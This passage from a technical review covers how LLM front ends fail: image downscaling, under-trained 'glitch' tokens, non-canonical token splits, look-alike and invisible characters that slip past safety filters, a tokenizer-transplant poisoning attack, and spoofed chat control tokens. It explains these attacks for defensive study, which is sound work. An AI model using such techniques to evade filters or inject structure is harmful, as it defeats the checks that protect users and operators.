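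Commercial models also do worse at low resolution, even when they reason more. OpenRouter's *Choosing the Optimal Image Input Detail Level in LLMs* reports a test with 1,730 questions from a visual benchmark. At OpenAI's low-detail setting, GPT-5.5 got 65.2 per cent right and used an average of 1,180 reasoning tokens per question. At the default detail, it got 79.0 per cent right with 730 tokens. Low detail also cost more, at 5.1 cents per question against 4.5. The accuracy gap was much smaller for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored 77.9 and 80.1 per cent. The test ran each setting once and did not check which details had disappeared, but it gives developers a reason to try a larger picture before paying for more reasoning.

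Ideally, a system would recognise which pictures need this. Cakiroglu and colleagues tested several routers, programs that decide whether an answer needs extra computation. One used the model's confidence and another used a score calculated from the preprocessed picture. Both sent all 80 certified pairs to extra steps that could not help. Five of the six routers trained on the model's internal state and on measured results correctly avoided extra steps on every pair.

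None of the routers produced a statistically reliable improvement on the ordinary items under the rules set in advance, although choosing the best action for each item with hindsight would have gained 5.8 points. A router that receives only the preprocessed picture has to treat two pictures the same way if preprocessing made them identical, even if only one needs a closer look.

The question can help indicate how much resolution a picture needs, since reading small print takes more pixels than writing a caption. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Resolution as a First-Class Decision*, call the choice of resolution "upstream and irreversible" and describe a router that bases it on the question and a 384 × 384 copy of the picture. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the router cut computation by 41 per cent, while the average score on 12 benchmarks fell only from 73.4 to 72.8. The score on MMMU, a test of college-level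 problems, fell further, from 57.4 to 54.0. If two pictures become identical at 384 × 384, the router will choose the same scale for both when given the same question. The question may still indicate that small print matters, even if the print is no longer visible in the copy.

### Natural images

The certified pairs prove that images with different meanings can reach the model as identical data, but they don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. Cakiroglu and colleagues took 200 images from existing benchmarks, and none had an original size that gave a whole-number scaling ratio. After they resized the images to a suitable size, 48 could carry the pattern at the contrast used in the main tests, and only 8 of those had clearly legible marks. In the other 192, the pattern would have pushed some pixels below 0 or above 255, or the marks were hard to make out against the background.

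The researchers added the marks on purpose, so the 8 legible cases are not an error rate either. The study did not measure how many natural mistakes result from detail lost in preprocessing. When the model misjudged the ordinary items, three further critiques all agreed with one another about half the time. Lost detail could explain this agreement, but so could a model that has the detail and consistently misreads it.

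Other attempts to sort errors by cause don't supply the missing figure. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) separated failures to recognise an object from failures to recall facts about it. To create cases of lost visual evidence, they degraded clear pictures until the model no longer recognised the object. They then kept only enough of these cases to match the number of objects the model had not recognised in the first place. This helps test whether a program can tell the causes apart, but the share of lost-evidence cases reflects the design of the test.

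*Seeing is not Enough* (2026) found that vision-language models could perceive evidence correctly and still not base their decision on it. Gemini was the exception, since better visual access alone fixed much of its behaviour. A larger image would therefore help some models more than others, even on the same task.

The front end can limit even a test that varies image resolution. *VisualOverload* tested InternVL3 models on the same crowded scenes at several sizes. On most tasks, accuracy rose slightly with size and then levelled off above 1920 × 1080 pixels. The paper attributes the plateau to the 12-tile limit, because the software shrinks much larger images and the model therefore gets no more detail from them.

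## Tokens the model rarely met in training

Unlike shrinking an image, which discards detail, tokenizing a text normally preserves every character. The model can still fail to process the text, because a token's embedding becomes meaningful only through training. An under-trained token, one that appeared rarely or never in training, may lack a meaningful embedding and become a glitch token.

### How entries go unused

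Developers usually build the tokenizer first, from a smaller body of text than they later use to train the model. A string that is common in the tokenizer's text gets its own entry, even if it is rare in the model's training text. For example, the toy vocabulary built earlier from "see", "need", "seed" and "feed" contains the entry "eed", which the tokenizer uses only for "need" and "feed". If the model's training text contains neither word, "eed" may never appear in it.

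Some entries go unused even when the tokenizer and the model are trained on the same text. The toy tokenizer had to create "ee" before "see" and "eed", but those longer entries then replaced "ee" in all 14 words of the training text. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) identifies such leftover fragments as a common source of under-trained tokens.

Each training step adjusts the input embeddings of the tokens that occur in that step's text. The embedding of a token that never occurs keeps its random starting values, unless the developers apply weight decay, which shrinks values slightly at every step. If each step shrinks an unused embedding by 0.01 per cent, less than 1 per cent of its length remains after 50,000 steps. When such a token later appears in an input, the model therefore receives a list of numbers that is either arbitrary or close to zero.

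### SolidGoldMagikarp

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, came across the problem while grouping the token embeddings of GPT models by similarity. The same strange strings, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" (with a leading space), kept turning up as the tokens nearest the groups' centres. These strings lay close to the centre of the whole vocabulary. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute".

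They then asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat each of the 50,257 entries. It managed all but a few thousand, which they passed to ChatGPT in lists of 50. That left 374 entries, which they sorted into about 133 "truly weird" and 241 "merely confused" ones. The "merely confused" entries were mostly word fragments. For example, ChatGPT repeated "bsite" as "website", an understandable mistake.

Some tokens that GPT-3 rarely met in training made it say that it couldn't hear, spell out unrelated words or insult the user. Asked to repeat one such string, it sometimes replied "You are a banana." It also gave different answers to the same prompt at a setting that should always produce the same one. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that the model rated several options almost equally, so tiny rounding errors decided between them.

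Many of the strings seemed to come from online shops, game logs and Reddit. Willison's *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* reports that one that later confused GPT-4 may be the name of a Reddit user who had posted 163,477 times in a counting forum. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the tokenizer's developers had used such pages, but that the model's more carefully selected training text left them out. By 14 February 2023 ChatGPT no longer showed the problem, but GPT-3 models on OpenAI's developer site still did.

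### Finding them from the weights

Land and Bartolo wanted to find under-trained tokens without prompting a model with every token in its vocabulary. A language model has an input embedding for each token and an output vector that it uses to score that token as the next one. Many models store the two in separate tables. In these models, Land and Bartolo looked for very short input embeddings, because weight decay shrinks the embeddings of unused tokens.

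Other models use one table for both purposes. There, every training step changes every row, because it lowers the scores of entries that were not the correct next token. Entries that are never correct all move in much the same direction. Land and Bartolo averaged the rows of entries known to be unused, such as placeholders, to get a reference vector u. For every other row e they calculated

distance = 1 − (e · u) / (|e| |u|)

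The distance is 0 if e points in the same direction as u and 1 if the two are at right angles. A small distance suggests that the entry is under-trained.

Neither measure gives a clear cut-off, so the researchers tested the most suspicious 2 per cent of each vocabulary. They used repetitive prompts that make a normal token very likely to come next, and confirmed an entry if its probability stayed below 1 per cent on every prompt. On the open model OLMo, they confirmed 175 of the 993 most suspicious entries, and 191 when they tested all 49,575 suitable entries. The measures also closely tracked how often each token occurred in OLMo's training data.

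They examined 24 open-weight models and found under-trained tokens in all of them, typically 0.1 to 1 per cent of the vocabulary.

| Model | Vocabulary | Entries tested | Confirmed | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 | 0.02% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 993 | 178 | 0.35% |
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 | 0.40% |
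| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 | 1.62% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 | 0.31% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 | 1.23% |

The first two rows are good evidence that training the tokenizer and the model on different texts is a major cause. GPT-NeoX's developers trained both on the same dataset, and only 10 entries failed. OLMo uses the same tokenizer but was trained on different data, and 178 failed. Similarly, GPT-J reuses GPT-2's tokenizer and has three times as many confirmed tokens as GPT-2 XL. SolidGoldMagikarp is among the confirmed tokens in GPT-J but not in GPT-2.

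The Qwen figure is probably too low. More than four in five of the entries tested failed, so more failing entries are likely to lie beyond the 2 per cent cut-off.

The developers of StarCoder2, a model for writing code, published their tokenizer's training data, so Land and Bartolo could trace several odd vocabulary entries to single files. One file demonstrated very long variable names by repeating filler text. Another listed solutions to a word game. A string repeated often enough in one file can enter the vocabulary, so Land and Bartolo suggest limiting how much any one document can count.

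Differences in preprocessing can also leave tokens untrained. In GPT-2, the tokens for the tab and carriage return characters appear untrained, which suggests that the developers cleaned the training text differently from user input.

Outsiders can't apply these measures to closed models, but they can ask a model to repeat likely candidates. Land and Bartolo found that every OpenAI model older than GPT-4o failed on many strings that were under-trained in open models with the same tokenizer. They also found under-trained tokens in the GPT-4o family, which has a different tokenizer. Some candidates from Claude 2's tokenizer caused problems in Claude 2.1, but none did in the Claude 3 family.

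### How common they are in newer models

Recent surveys report far higher numbers, mainly because they use broader definitions. The table compares three results for Llama models with the same vocabulary size.

| Study | Model | What counts as a failure | Entries tested | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo | Llama 3 8B | Probability below 1% on every prompt | 2,540 | 556 |
| *GlitchMiner* | Llama 3.1 8B | Wrong repetition on all three prompts | 2,000 | 1,164 |
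| *GlitchPatch* | Llama 3.1 8B | Any error in repeating, spelling or counting characters | 128,256 | 22,026 |

*GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) searches for vocabulary entries that make the model most uncertain about its next token. Across ten models, its first 2,000 candidates contained 980 glitch tokens on average, compared with 886 for Land and Bartolo's embedding method and 83 for a detector from *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024), which looks for clusters of similar embeddings. Land and Bartolo's method found only 186 on Llama 2, where GlitchMiner found 532, but it did slightly better than GlitchMiner on Qwen2.5. It remains a good first check that needs little compute.

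The most recent survey, *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, October 2026), tested every vocabulary entry of ten open-weight models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8. Between 11.9 and 19.5 per cent of entries failed at least one of three tasks.

These figures measure a model's skill as well as its training on each token. Llama 3.1 70B has the same vocabulary as the 8B version but failed on 15,878 entries, compared with 22,026 for the 8B. On between 15 and 29 per cent of the flagged entries, the model failed only the counting task. Spelling is also hard for a model that receives a whole string as a single number. Many of the flagged entries probably work well enough in ordinary sentences, so the survey doesn't show that a tenth or more of a current vocabulary is severely under-trained.

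An estimate for gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI released in 2025, is closer to the older range. *What GPT-OSS leaks about OpenAI's training data* (Finke, 2025) counted about 936 entries with very short embeddings, or about 0.5 per cent of the 201,088-entry vocabulary listed in OpenAI's *gpt-oss* documentation. A reader of the article objected that many factors affect an embedding's length, and that length indicates disuse only if the developers applied weight decay to a separate input table. The entries Finke counted are therefore candidates that still need testing with prompts.

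Evidence on the newest closed models is thin. Tang and colleagues say that the problem persists in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but they cite a bug report and a forum post. The post, *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, describes an ordinary English phrase that refers to missing text. Its author thinks the model treated the phrase as an unfinished prompt and continued it, which would be a different fault from mishandling a token it rarely met in training.

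### Tokens that contain part of a character

Computers usually store text in UTF-8, which uses one to four bytes per character. English letters take one byte each, but the mathematical symbol ∀ ("for all") takes three, written E2 88 80. A tokenizer that merges bytes does so without regard to character boundaries, so it may split this symbol into one token for E2 88 and another for 80. Neither token forms a character on its own, so both are called incomplete tokens.

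Land and Bartolo excluded incomplete tokens from their main tests because a prompt can't contain half a character. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested these tokens in pairs in *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*. They suspected that an incomplete token depends heavily on its neighbours, since it normally appears only beside a few others that complete it. So they combined incomplete tokens that form valid characters together but hardly ever occur side by side.

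Models often failed on these "improbable bigrams". When the researchers split the same phrases into different tokens, the failure rate fell by 90 per cent on Llama 3.1. The characters had not changed, so unfamiliar text can't explain most of the failures.

Incomplete tokens can also make a model's output invalid. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) proves that any vocabulary containing an entry that is not valid UTF-8 can produce invalid output, because an output made of that entry alone is invalid. The proof covers vocabularies that merge bytes freely, such as those of OpenAI, Qwen and Llama 3. It also covers the Gemma and Mistral vocabularies in the study, which require whole characters in their ordinary entries but keep single bytes as a fallback for rare text. The proof doesn't show how often a model produces invalid output.

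Software that converts tokens to text one at a time can also garble valid output. Converting the bytes E2 88 and then 80 separately produces two replacement symbols (the "�" that marks unreadable text), but joining them first produces ∀. Four widely used programs for running language models, Hugging Face TGI, vLLM, OpenLLM and SGLang, had this bug when they sent answers to users piece by piece. Their developers fixed it by holding back bytes until they form a complete character.

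Tools that force a model's output to follow a grammar, such as the rules of a programming language, had a similar problem. Firestone and colleagues used one of these tools, SynCode, to make a model respond to each of 100 tweets with a single emoji. The old version of SynCode, which checked characters, crashed every time. A new version that checked bytes never crashed, and the emoji was correct 62 per cent of the time.

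Deleting invalid bytes to repair text is risky. Firestone and colleagues cite a warning in the Unicode standard that deletion joins the text on either side, which can change its meaning and is especially dangerous in program code.

Some vocabularies have the opposite fault and lack certain bytes. StarCoder2's tokenizer has no entry for one valid byte and replaces it with the end-of-text marker. *TokEval* (2026) reports that three tokenizers trained on English text lacked every byte that did not occur in their training sample. Developers can prevent this by including all 256 byte values from the start.

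### Moving tokens from one model to another

An embedding can also be unsuitable because it comes from another model. Developers often combine open-weight models instead of training new ones. If the models' vocabularies differ, a tool may transplant the tokenizer by giving one model (the base) new embeddings for tokens that only the other (the donor) has.

When a tool transplants tokens from a donor model into a base model, it has to calculate embeddings for the tokens the base has never trained on. Common tools describe each new token as a weighted mixture of tokens that both models share, then use the same coefficients in the base. But the two models represent the shared tokens differently. *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can exploit this difference by adding a token to the donor that is almost inactive there but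 appears frequently in the base model's output after the transplant.

The attack is a supply-chain risk because someone who tests the donor before using it would notice little wrong. Liu and colleagues demonstrated it on 65 donor-base pairs. One donor model, Gemma-2-2B, worked against 13 base models from five families, although each base needed its own added entry. The attacker has to read the published weights of both models to design an entry, but changes only the donor's vocabulary and needs no access to the developer's computer.

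Removing the token's effect proved difficult. Merging the resulting model with a clean one left the added entry in place. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of extra parameters, suppressed the token mainly on prompts that resembled the new training data. Simple statistical filters did not detect the token.

The attack has limited effects, however. It makes a string chosen by the attacker appear in the model's answers, which could make a service unusable or embarrass its owner, but Liu and colleagues did not show that the attack steals data or controls the model's actions. It also depends on a workflow that accepts new entries automatically. Before deployment, a developer can quarantine unfamiliar entries and test how often the combined model produces them.

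### Odd output and actual harm

A model's failure to repeat a string matters more when the string is a name that a program has to copy exactly or look up than when it is meaningless. In one example from *GlitchPatch*, a model asked about a software library described a game instead, because the library's name was a single glitch token. Adding a space to the name produced the right answer.

Tang and colleagues tested this more widely, on five models with 2,000 glitch tokens for each. The tasks were answering questions about a named thing, copying text and completing names in code. The models failed at least one of these tasks on 70.7 per cent of the tokens. That rate is a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers chose tokens that the models handled badly. When they replaced each glitch token with normal tokens that spell the same text, average accuracy rose from 45.2 to 67.8 per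 cent. Much of the original error therefore came from the glitch tokens themselves, but about a third of the answers were still wrong.

Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) also linked glitch tokens to unsafe output in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*. Their average rate before repair was 96 per cent, about four times the 23 per cent in *GlitchPatch*, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

Unusual tokens can also crash the software that runs a model. The talk *Token Injection* (Black Hat Europe, 2025) showed that control tokens, which normally mark the structure of a conversation, could do this when they appeared in a user's input. Such a crash doesn't depend on what the model has learned about the tokens, and it can interrupt the service for other users.

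Rare entries can also reveal training data. Finke used them to argue that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on phrases from adult websites. According to *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026), rare entries provide most of the evidence for whether a tokenizer was trained on a particular dataset. But a strange phrase in the vocabulary isn't necessarily a glitch token. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) found groups of ethically concerning words in a small Qwen model. These words had apparently occurred too often in training, not too rarely.

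The best-supported harms so far are wrong answers about particular strings and crashes in the software around the model. Land and Bartolo warn that the risk grows as agents retrieve outside documents, because those documents may contain a troublesome string, either by accident or because somebody put it there.

### Preventing and repairing them

Developers can most easily prevent under-trained tokens before training the main model. Land and Bartolo recommend training the tokenizer on representative text and applying the same preprocessing to its training data, the model's training data and users' input. A small test run can then show which tokens rarely appear in training. Developers should also convert every token to text and back. In Cohere's Command R models, this check revealed more than 1,400 emoji tokens that the tokenizer could never produce.

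A different tokenizer design can also reduce the number of under-trained tokens. *MUTANT* (2025) describes a tokenizer for Indian languages that fills the last tenth of its vocabulary with multi-word phrases instead of more word fragments. Of two small models trained on the same text, the one with this tokenizer had far fewer under-trained tokens.

Pruning the vocabulary is difficult once a model is in use. Tang and colleagues tried deleting the merge rule that creates each glitch token. On Llama 3.1 8B, this repaired about 8,100 entries but broke about 10,300 others. Many glitch tokens are fragments that the tokenizer merges to form common words, so deleting them changes how it splits those words. Deleting only the few hundred worst entries would probably do less damage, but Tang and colleagues did not test that. Pruning also may not hide the training data, because *Tokenizer Tokens Tell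 Training Tales* found that the way text splits after pruning still leaves a trace.

A provider can repair glitch tokens without changing the tokenizer by retraining or editing the model. In tests on ten models, directly changing the embeddings of glitch tokens repaired 58 per cent of them on average, and adding a small trained component repaired 71 per cent. The provider then has to test the model again, since the changes slightly lowered scores on general benchmarks.

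Blocking known glitch tokens in users' input is simple, but it also blocks legitimate names and code that contain them. GlitchPatch instead replaces each glitch token's number with the numbers of normal tokens that spell the same text. Tang and colleagues searched for the best replacements in advance, which took between 20 minutes and about two hours per model on eight graphics processors. The replacements repaired 85 per cent of glitch tokens on average and slowed the models by less than 0.1 per cent. The method leaves the numbers of normal tokens unchanged, so none of those tokens got worse.

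The 85 per cent figure may somewhat overstate the method's success, because the researchers chose replacements by how well the model could repeat, spell and count with them, then tested them on reworded versions of the same tasks. Even so, substitution is the most practical repair for a deployed model, because a provider can add or remove it without changing the weights. It doesn't work for glitch tokens that no combination of normal tokens can spell, which made up 5 per cent of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B. The provider also has to rebuild the list of replacements whenever the model or tokenizer changes.

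## One text, several token sequences

GlitchPatch can replace a glitch token with normal tokens because several token sequences can usually spell the same text. Developers train models almost entirely on the sequence that the tokenizer normally produces. Researchers call any other valid sequence a non-canonical tokenization. A model may handle such a sequence badly even though the text is the same.

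### The valid splits of one word

*Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "revolution" as an example. Its toy vocabulary contains every single letter and the longer entries "re", "ol", "ution" and "revolution". The tokenizer normally encodes the whole word as one token. If the word is split, "re" can be one token or two, "ol" one or two, and "ution" one or five, while "v" is always its own token. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 splits, or nine possible token sequences including the whole word. Ten such words in a row would have 9¹⁰ possible sequences, about 3.5 billion.

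All nine splits convert back to the same text, "revolution". But the model looks up one embedding for the whole word and ten for the letter-by-letter version. The whole-word token appeared in many contexts in the training data, while the sequence of ten single-letter tokens may hardly ever have appeared.

### Accuracy under unusual splits

Steger and colleagues measured how much this matters with multiple-choice questions, splitting each question either at random or in the worst way they could find. Let z_c(v) be the probability that the model gives answer c when the question arrives as token sequence v, and let y be the correct answer. The worst-case split is the valid v that maximises

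max_{c≠y} z_c(v) − z_y(v)

The researchers looked for the way of splitting the text into tokens that gives the largest margin by which the most probable wrong answer beats the right one. They could not try billions of splits, so they searched among neighbouring ones and stopped when none increased the margin. The true worst case may therefore be worse than the one they report.

Their main test, Language Game, asks about letters and word lengths, such as which of four words is shortest. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama model of about one billion parameters on these questions. With normal splits in training and testing, the model got 94.0 per cent right. Random splits in the test lowered its score by 29.8 percentage points, and worst-case splits lowered it to 6.1 per cent.

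Fine-tuning on randomly split questions recovered most of the loss. The best method raised accuracy under worst-case splits to 69.6 per cent, and several versions lost no accuracy under random splits. Accuracy on normal splits stayed between 92.8 and 96.2 per cent, and the trained model needed no more compute to run.

One earlier training method repeatedly cuts a token into two smaller ones, so it can never produce "re", "vol", "ution" if neither "revol" nor "volution" is in the vocabulary. Models trained on a fuller range of splits held up better when the researchers searched more widely for bad ones.

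Language Game probably exaggerates the effect, because a split can expose the letters that a question is about. Some of the retrained models scored up to 6 points higher on random splits than on normal ones. The researchers also tested an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on more ordinary questions, without retraining it. They put ten solved examples before each question, split either normally or at random.

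| Benchmark | Normal splits throughout | Question split at random | Question and examples split at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language Game | 83.9% | 70.3% | 81.7% |
| ARC-E (school science) | 78.1% | 71.3% | 75.2% |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 92.0% | 84.6% | 87.0% |
| CSQA (common sense) | 68.3% | 63.0% | 63.8% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a text) | 54.8% | 50.2% | 51.0% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 81.4% | 79.5% | 80.4% |
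| SocialIQA (social situations) | 52.4% | 45.1% | 49.8% |

On the six general benchmarks, random splits lowered scores by about 5.5 points on average, and randomly split examples recovered a little over 2 of those points. Worst-case splits lowered scores far more. In a version of Language Game with five examples, they cut the larger model's accuracy from 83.8 to 18.8 per cent, and randomly split examples raised it to between 45 and 51 per cent.

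The researchers used ten random splits of each question only to measure average accuracy. They did not test whether having a model answer several splits of a question and taking a vote would work as a defense. This would also multiply the computation needed for every answer.

Using random splits from the start of training can make a model worse at predicting normally split text. The researchers trained a small, 50-million-parameter model this way and measured its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity fell from 475 to 30 on randomly split text but rose from 30 to 53 on normally split text. Part of the model's capacity went into predicting unusual splits that it would never need to write. Fine-tuning avoids this because developers can split the questions at random and the answers normally.

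Steger and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how much a model's output can change. The limit grows with the square root of the number of changed tokens. The proof compares the two sequences position by position, but splitting one token in two shifts every later token. Far more positions can therefore change than the proof allows for, which makes the experiments better evidence than the formula.

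### Strings that look alike

Someone typing into a chat window can't choose how the tokenizer splits the text. But that person, or a web page, can supply different characters that look the same, which also changes the tokens.

In Unicode, the last letter of "café" can be either the single character é or a plain e followed by a separate accent that the screen draws on top of it. The word takes five bytes in UTF-8 the first way and six the second, so a tokenizer may split the two versions differently. Converting all text to one of Unicode's standard versions, called normal forms, removes this difference. The conversion does not merge the Latin a with the look-alike Cyrillic а, and it leaves many invisible characters in place.

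In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) made the first broad study of how such differences affect language software. They used invisible characters, look-alike letters (homoglyphs), control characters that reverse the display order, and backspaces that hide a character from the reader but not from the program. They tested five open models from Facebook, IBM and Hugging Face, and three commercial services: Google Translate, Microsoft's translation service and Google's Perspective, which rates how toxic a comment is.

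A single change often reduced accuracy noticeably, and three were enough to make most of the systems useless. Google Translate turned a company's name into the Russian for "father" when one Latin letter was swapped for its Cyrillic lookalike. A model that judges whether one sentence follows from another gave the attacker's chosen answer 80 per cent of the time with up to five changes, against about 33 per cent with none. IBM's toxicity classifier lost up to 75 per cent of its performance. The tests of the commercial services used only 20 sentences for each translator and 50 for Perspective.

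Invisible characters had no effect on three of the open models. The researchers think those models' tokenizers probably discarded the characters, or that the characters had appeared in the training data. In the other systems, the tokenizer replaced an unrecognized character with an "unknown" marker and often broke the surrounding word into pieces. Byte-level vocabularies don't need such a marker, but a rare character may still become several tokens that seldom appeared in training.

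As a general defence, Boucher and colleagues rendered the text as an image and used character recognition to turn it back into text, which keeps only what a person would see. On the open translation model, this stopped every attack except some that used look-alike letters. It also lowered the translation score on untouched text by 6.2 per cent, because character recognition makes mistakes.

Later studies found the problem in other products. In *Boosting Big Brother* (2023), Boucher, Pajola and colleagues used unusual encodings to manipulate results on Google, Bing and an open-source search engine. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), Salman, Islam and colleagues tested three phone apps, three online services and 11 open-weight models as spam filters for text messages. They first checked which characters survive the phone network. Invisible and look-alike characters arrived intact on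 an Android phone and an iPhone, but the sending app corrupted the control characters that reverse the display order, so they dropped that method.

All the filters were vulnerable, though they were not strong even on unaltered messages, where the best app missed 8 per cent of spam and one online service missed 85 per cent. The researchers also trained their own models on altered spam. This helped against alterations similar to those in training, but much less against look-alike letters when training had left them out.

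Large language models cope better with some of these characters. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that the most popular models can often detect a look-alike and restore the original. Some substitutions still worked, including a version of the digit 7 that people read easily and Gemini did not recognise. The study searched for characters that models misread, so it does not show how common such characters are.

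### When a filter and a model process different text

A filter that checks messages before a model receives them is a separate program, often with its own tokenizer and rules for cleaning up characters. Suppose a shop's filter forwards every message containing the word "refund" to staff, and a language model answers the rest. A customer copies the word from a web page and unknowingly includes an invisible character. The filter compares the characters correctly, finds no match and lets the message through, but the model may still understand the request and answer it.

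The filter also fails if it deletes invisible characters before its check but the application forwards the original message, because the model then receives a text the filter didn't check. Published work has used such mismatches and unusual token splits against both safety filters and safety training.

The obvious remedy is to normalise the text once, before the filter, and give the filter and the model the same result. Any later step that changes the text means that the model again receives something the filter did not check. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) recommends treating decoded or transformed content as untrusted until the system has classified it again. This rule is sound, but the paper's proposed design for enforcing it still needs an experimental test.

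Normalising can also damage legitimate text. Removing invisible characters would split some emoji into their parts and misspell Persian words that need such a character between certain letters. Turning every Cyrillic а into a Latin a would corrupt genuine Russian. Flagging words that mix alphabets is less destructive, but it will sometimes flag brand names and mathematics.

A filter and a model may also interpret the same text differently, because they may split it differently and have learned from different data. Salman and colleagues combine several filters with different tokenizers, so that a change that misleads one is less likely to mislead them all. Their most robust rule treats a message as spam if any filter flags it, but this also blocks more genuine messages. If three filters each wrongly flag 4 per cent of genuine messages, and their mistakes are independent, the combination wrongly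 flags 1 − 0.96³, or 11.5 per cent. The researchers therefore advise against the most sensitive settings for bank messages and login codes.

### Token sequences that nobody can type

Researchers who test open-weight models can feed them token numbers directly. Customers of a hosted service usually can't, since it accepts only text. A token sequence is reachable if some text produces it, which software can check by converting the tokens to text and back:

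T(D(v)) = v

Here D turns the sequence v into text, and T is the tokenizer. For example, the toy tokenizer built earlier turns "seed" into 7, 1 (see + d), so no typed text can produce the sequence 5, 8 (s + eed).

Checking the pieces separately misses any merge across their boundary. On its own, "s" becomes 5 and "eed" becomes 8, so both pass, but the tokenizer merges letters from the two once the software joins them. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing the robustness of language models, describes this error in earlier research software, which checked the attacker's added text without the text on either side of it. The toolbox tokenizes the whole conversation at once.

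The check's developers tested it on 750,000 candidate inputs from 3,000 runs of an automated attack. It rejected 2 per cent more sequences than existing checks did, and it made a difference in 94 per cent of the runs. In some cases, up to 15 per cent of the candidates that had passed the older checks were unreachable.

The corrected software measured success rates up to 28 per cent higher on some models, with the same weights, test questions and attack algorithm, even though rejecting candidates should make an attack look weaker. This is probably because the old software optimised attacks against a slightly wrong input. The corrections also fixed misplaced spaces and the tokens that mark the end of a turn, and *AdversariaLLM* does not separate the effects of these changes. Earlier tests could therefore count attacks that nobody could carry out through a chat window, while also underestimating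 how well a properly prepared attack would work.

Reachability also limits the practical risk from the worst-case splits of Steger and colleagues. These splits are a direct concern for open-weight models and for any service that accepts token numbers. For a service that accepts only text and tokenizes it as a whole, they mainly show how fragile the model is. An application can still produce unusual splits by accident if it tokenizes a template and a user's message separately and then joins the token numbers. A service that receives token numbers can apply the same check to them and replace any unusual split with the normal one.

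### Characters per token

The tokenizer can also help detect text disguised with a cipher or an encoding. Common words get long tokens, but disguised text rarely matches a long token, so the tokenizer splits it into short ones. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) gives the example of a 613-character passage. GPT-4o's tokenizer needs 128 tokens for the English version (4.8 characters per token) and 294 for a version with every letter shifted three places in the alphabet (2.1 characters per token).

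They disguised each of about 20,000 English prompts in five ways and, for each of four tokenizers, found the threshold that best separated the disguised prompts from the originals. The thresholds lay between 2.69 and 2.92 characters per token, and overall accuracy was between 99.7 and 99.9 per cent. The check adds almost no computation, because the system has to tokenize the text anyway, and it worked on texts as short as about three tokens.

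Zychlinski and Kainan give no false-alarm rate, but their accuracy figures set an upper limit on it. For each disguise, they compared equal numbers of ordinary and disguised prompts. If accuracy is a, the share of ordinary prompts flagged is at most 2(1 − a), which it reaches when every error is a false alarm.

| Tokenizer | Dividing line (characters per token) | Accuracy on four of the five disguises | Highest possible false-alarm rate |
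|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.6% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.4% | 1.2% |

The true rates are probably close to these limits. Accuracy was the same for four very different disguises, which is what we would expect if the filter caught nearly all of them and wrongly flagged the same few ordinary prompts each time. A service that receives a million ordinary prompts a day would wrongly flag roughly 4,000 to 12,000 of them.

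Real traffic would probably produce more false alarms. The researchers chose the thresholds on the same prompts they used to measure accuracy. People also paste in product codes, web addresses and tables of numbers, which split into short tokens too. Chinese and Arabic look much like disguised English by this measure, so the researchers recognise such scripts with a second tokenizer, GPT-2's, which breaks many of their characters into incomplete tokens. This prevents false alarms on ordinary Chinese but leaves disguised Chinese unexamined.

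The average is also a poor way to detect the small changes described above. If one look-alike letter added three tokens to the English passage, the figure would fall from 4.8 to 4.7, still far from the dividing line. Measuring a few tokens at a time would make a local change stand out more, and Zychlinski and Kainan suggest this for disguised passages inside normal text. But they illustrate it with a single example, and a long document gives such a filter many more chances to raise a false alarm. The signal is best used to decide which messages to examine further.

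### Reserved control tokens

A chat model receives a whole conversation as one sequence of tokens. Reserved control tokens mark where each turn begins and ends and whether the system, the user or the model wrote it. The service normally adds these tokens from a template, and its customers supply only the messages. But each control token also has a written form, which a user may type, perhaps when asking about the template.

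An unsafe tokenizer setting converts user text that spells out a control token into the real token, and the model then cannot tell the user's words from the structure added by the service. The safe method is to tokenize messages with control-token recognition switched off, so that the written form splits into ordinary tokens, and to let only the template insert the real ones. Normalisation has to come before this step because it can change characters that passed an earlier check into ones that spell a control token. The same rule should apply to web pages, files and tool results, which reach the model in the same token sequence.

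Mistakes with control tokens also distort research. *AdversariaLLM* reports that some publicly available models had templates that differed from the original developers' defaults or had the wrong end-of-turn tokens. Some templates insert the current date, so the same test can give different results on different days. The toolbox therefore saves the complete sequence of token numbers the model received at every step.

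## Does front-end design belong in a safety case?

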